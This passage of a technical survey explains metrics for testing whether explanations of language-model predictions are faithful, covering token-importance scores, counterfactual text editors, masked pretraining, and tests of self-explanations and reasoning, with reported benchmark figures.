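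The table shows the effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own importance measure, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing blanks each token inside the model and measures the effect.

| Importance measure | Words kept on average | Uncorrected soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
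| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, ahead of every established method, because they kept the most words.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every importance score to a power α, which they choose so that the average equals a target π. Every explanation then keeps the same expected number of words. For example, with a text of four tokens and a target of 0.35:

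| Explanation | Original scores | Expected tokens kept | α | Adjusted scores | Expected tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.81, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.9 | 1/2 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Dense | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.81, 0.25, 0.25, 0.09 | 1.4 |

The adjustment preserves the ranking of the tokens, and an explanation can no longer gain by giving every token a high score. A score of exactly zero stays at zero, so an explanation with many zeros cannot reach a high target. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

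With this correction, Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both main models. It averaged 0.919 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.520 on Mistral-7B, while random scores averaged 0.779 and 0.499. Its lead on Llama-3.1-8B depends on one dataset, BoolQ, where it scored 2.398 (corrected comprehensiveness can exceed 1). Without BoolQ, its average on Llama-3.1-8B would be 0.55, slightly behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the model's internal activations with those for a blank input. No method clearly led on sufficiency.

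Deletion and insertion curves gave a different ranking. Huang and Chan removed or restored 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the predicted class differed from the original. A larger area under the curve is therefore better for deletion, and a smaller one is better for insertion. The figures are averages over three classification datasets.

| Importance measure | Llama: deletion | Llama: insertion | Mistral: deletion | Mistral: insertion |
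|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 0.175 | 0.271 | 0.174 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.142 | 0.261 | 0.142 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |

Grad-ELLM ranked third of nine on deletion and seventh on insertion for both models. Huang and Chan attribute this to its dense explanations. When many tokens have similar scores, a little noise can change their order, and deletion and insertion depend only on the order. Soft scores are less sensitive to this noise because tokens with similar importance have a similar chance of remaining.

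The choice between the two tests should depend on how people will see the explanation. If an interface highlights the top five words, their order matters and a deletion test is more relevant. If it shades every word by importance, the sizes of the scores matter too, and a soft score with a fixed target tests them.

Even with the correction, the importance measures beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the measures rank the top words badly. The test also takes much more computation than ordinary comprehensiveness because it averages 15 random versions of the text at each of 19 targets. Each score therefore takes 285 forward passes per text, or 285,000 for the common job's 1,000 test texts.

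### Replacing important words with natural text

Blanking a token's representation still produces an input that the model would never encounter in normal use. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, instead have a second language model, the editor, rewrite the important words:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens that the importance measure ranks highest.
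2. Give the editor the masked text and the label that the tested model considered second most likely.
3. Let the editor fill the gaps to fit that label.
4. If the tested model's prediction does not change, repeat with 20% masked, and so on up to 50%.

The score is the average percentage of tokens masked, and lower is better. The tested model receives only complete sentences, since the mask tokens go only to the editor. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained the editor by masking 5% to 50% of the tokens in labeled texts and having it restore the originals.

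They checked how natural the altered texts were for two versions of Gemma-2B, one fine-tuned for the task and one trained to follow general instructions. The table gives the share of altered SST-2 texts to which the model assigned a lower probability than to 99% of the original ones. They used a gradient measure to choose which tokens to replace.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
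| New words from a Pythia-2.8B editor | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| New words from a GPT-J-6B editor | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| None (words deleted) | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Attention mask | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |

The attention mask and the mask token worked best for BERT in Hase and colleagues' experiments, but they are the worst choices here for the instruction-tuned model. An evaluator should therefore test a replacement method on a general-purpose model before using it there, even if it worked well for BERT.

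The low figures for the fine-tuned model offer limited reassurance. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning can make a model worse at distinguishing ordinary text from unusual text. A model may therefore respond erratically to a masked text even when it fails to detect that the text is unusual.

For the fine-tuned model on SST-2, the editor had to replace 33.5% of the tokens when they were chosen by the gradient measure, compared with 44.6% when they were chosen at random. For the instruction-tuned model, the difference was smaller (41.4% compared with 44.8%). On AG-News, no measure consistently beat random choices for the instruction-tuned model. Integrated gradients did about as badly as random choices on SST-2, but this may be because it used only five steps, compared with 50 in the Recursive ROAR experiments.

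Natural text introduces a different problem, because the editor adds evidence as well as removing it. In "I really liked it", the editor could replace "really" with "hardly" and change the prediction, even if the classifier had relied entirely on "liked". The score therefore partly measures how easily contrary evidence can be inserted at the highlighted positions. Comparing with random positions only partly corrects for this, since an importance measure could favour positions where insertion is easy without being faithful. The method also needs up to five newly written texts per explanation, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested it only on classification.

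Averaging over every possible replacement, as Shilpika and colleagues do, avoids an editor that aims for a particular label. They define a prompt token's importance for a whole answer as:

importance = log[P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown)]

A generative model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, but a plausible replacement also has to fit the tokens after it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each replacement from the probability of the entire prompt containing it. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this means evaluating 2 million altered prompts, which is too many for a routine test.

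### Training on masked text from the start

Steerling-8B has a mask token because it was trained to generate text by restoring masked words. Its developers drew masking rates evenly between 0% and 100%, as in masked fine-tuning of classifiers, but did so throughout pretraining. They used a separate rate for each block of text. The model was therefore trained to handle missing words before anyone tried to explain its answers.

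Madsen, Ismail and colleagues split faithfulness into two conditions. *Validity* requires that the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the test uses. *Agreement* requires that the importance scores predict the effect of the change. Masked training is meant to provide validity, but it does not guarantee agreement, because an importance measure can still rank the wrong words first. A deletion test is needed to check the ranking.

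Steerling's explanations use integrated gradients, with the mask token as the reference input. The paper says the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask token to the real word. However, Nguyen, one of its authors, points out elsewhere that such paths pass through points that correspond to no real token. The model was trained on only the two ends of the path. A deletion test uses only those ends, so masked training supports the test better than it supports integrated gradients.

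Masked fine-tuning still has two weaknesses. Its training masks are random while an evaluator's are targeted, and it cannot help with models that already exist. The loss in general ability appears modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But its developers also added a layer of human-readable concepts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masked training.

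### Explanations written in sentences

Language models can also explain an answer in words, either afterwards or as reasoning beforehand. These explanations don't provide a ranking of tokens to delete, so tests alter the input or the stated reasoning.

One test inserts a word into the prompt and checks whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. For example, adding "secretly" to "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" may change a model's answer about Jordan's motive from helping to taking credit. A faithful explanation should then mention "secretly". The Phi-CCT score is the correlation, over many prompts, between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word.

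Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used this test as a training reward. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models scored near zero before training. Afterward, they scored 0.536 and 0.404 for inserted words, and 0.664 and 0.607 for inserted opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". On a balanced test set with equal error rates, a correlation of 0.664 means that the explanation is right about the insertion 83% of the time. (The paper also reports 0.664 and 0.607 for a different training task, so one pair may be a copying error.) Training on one type of insertion hardly helped with the other, so the score is weak evidence about influences that the training did not cover.

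Other tests cut the model's reasoning short, replace it with dots or add a mistake to it. If the model relied on the reasoning, its answer should change. If a test only paraphrases the reasoning, the answer should stay the same. CC-SHAP instead checks whether the same input tokens mattered for the answer and for the explanation.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* checks these tests by editing facts stored in a model. One model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both answer "No" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one model is unfaithful to the other. A good test should score the fitting explanation higher. The table shows how often the tests did so for reasoning written before the answer, with Qwen-2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second.

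| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 56% / 56% | 56% / 51% | 61% / 58% | 51% / 54% |
| Add a mistake | 49% / 41% | 58% / 60% | 58% / 42% | 44% / 55% |
| Replace it with dots | 82% / 28% | 55% / 55% | 43% / 27% | 52% / 47% |
| Cut it short | 75% / 42% | 50% / 30% | 47% / 29% | 49% / 47% |
| CC-SHAP | 56% / 60% | 32% / 94% | 54% / 51% | 49% / 54% |

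Paraphrasing was the most reliable, and was significantly better than chance in five of the eight cases, possibly because a paraphrase is still natural text, unlike a row of dots. But paraphrasing never exceeded 61%, which is too low to judge a single explanation. No test was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions.

The 94% for CC-SHAP deserves little weight. On the analogies, the edited models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one less than half the time, so the edits probably often failed.

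For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP did best, scoring 35% to 90%. The word-insertion test scored 0% throughout, which the experiment's design made almost inevitable. The researchers wrote both explanations in advance, so neither was likely to mention a randomly inserted word, and ties count as failures. Ties also explain why yes-or-no versions of the reasoning tests did badly. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 1% for Qwen on fact-checking, compared with 82% when they measured the change in the answer's probability.
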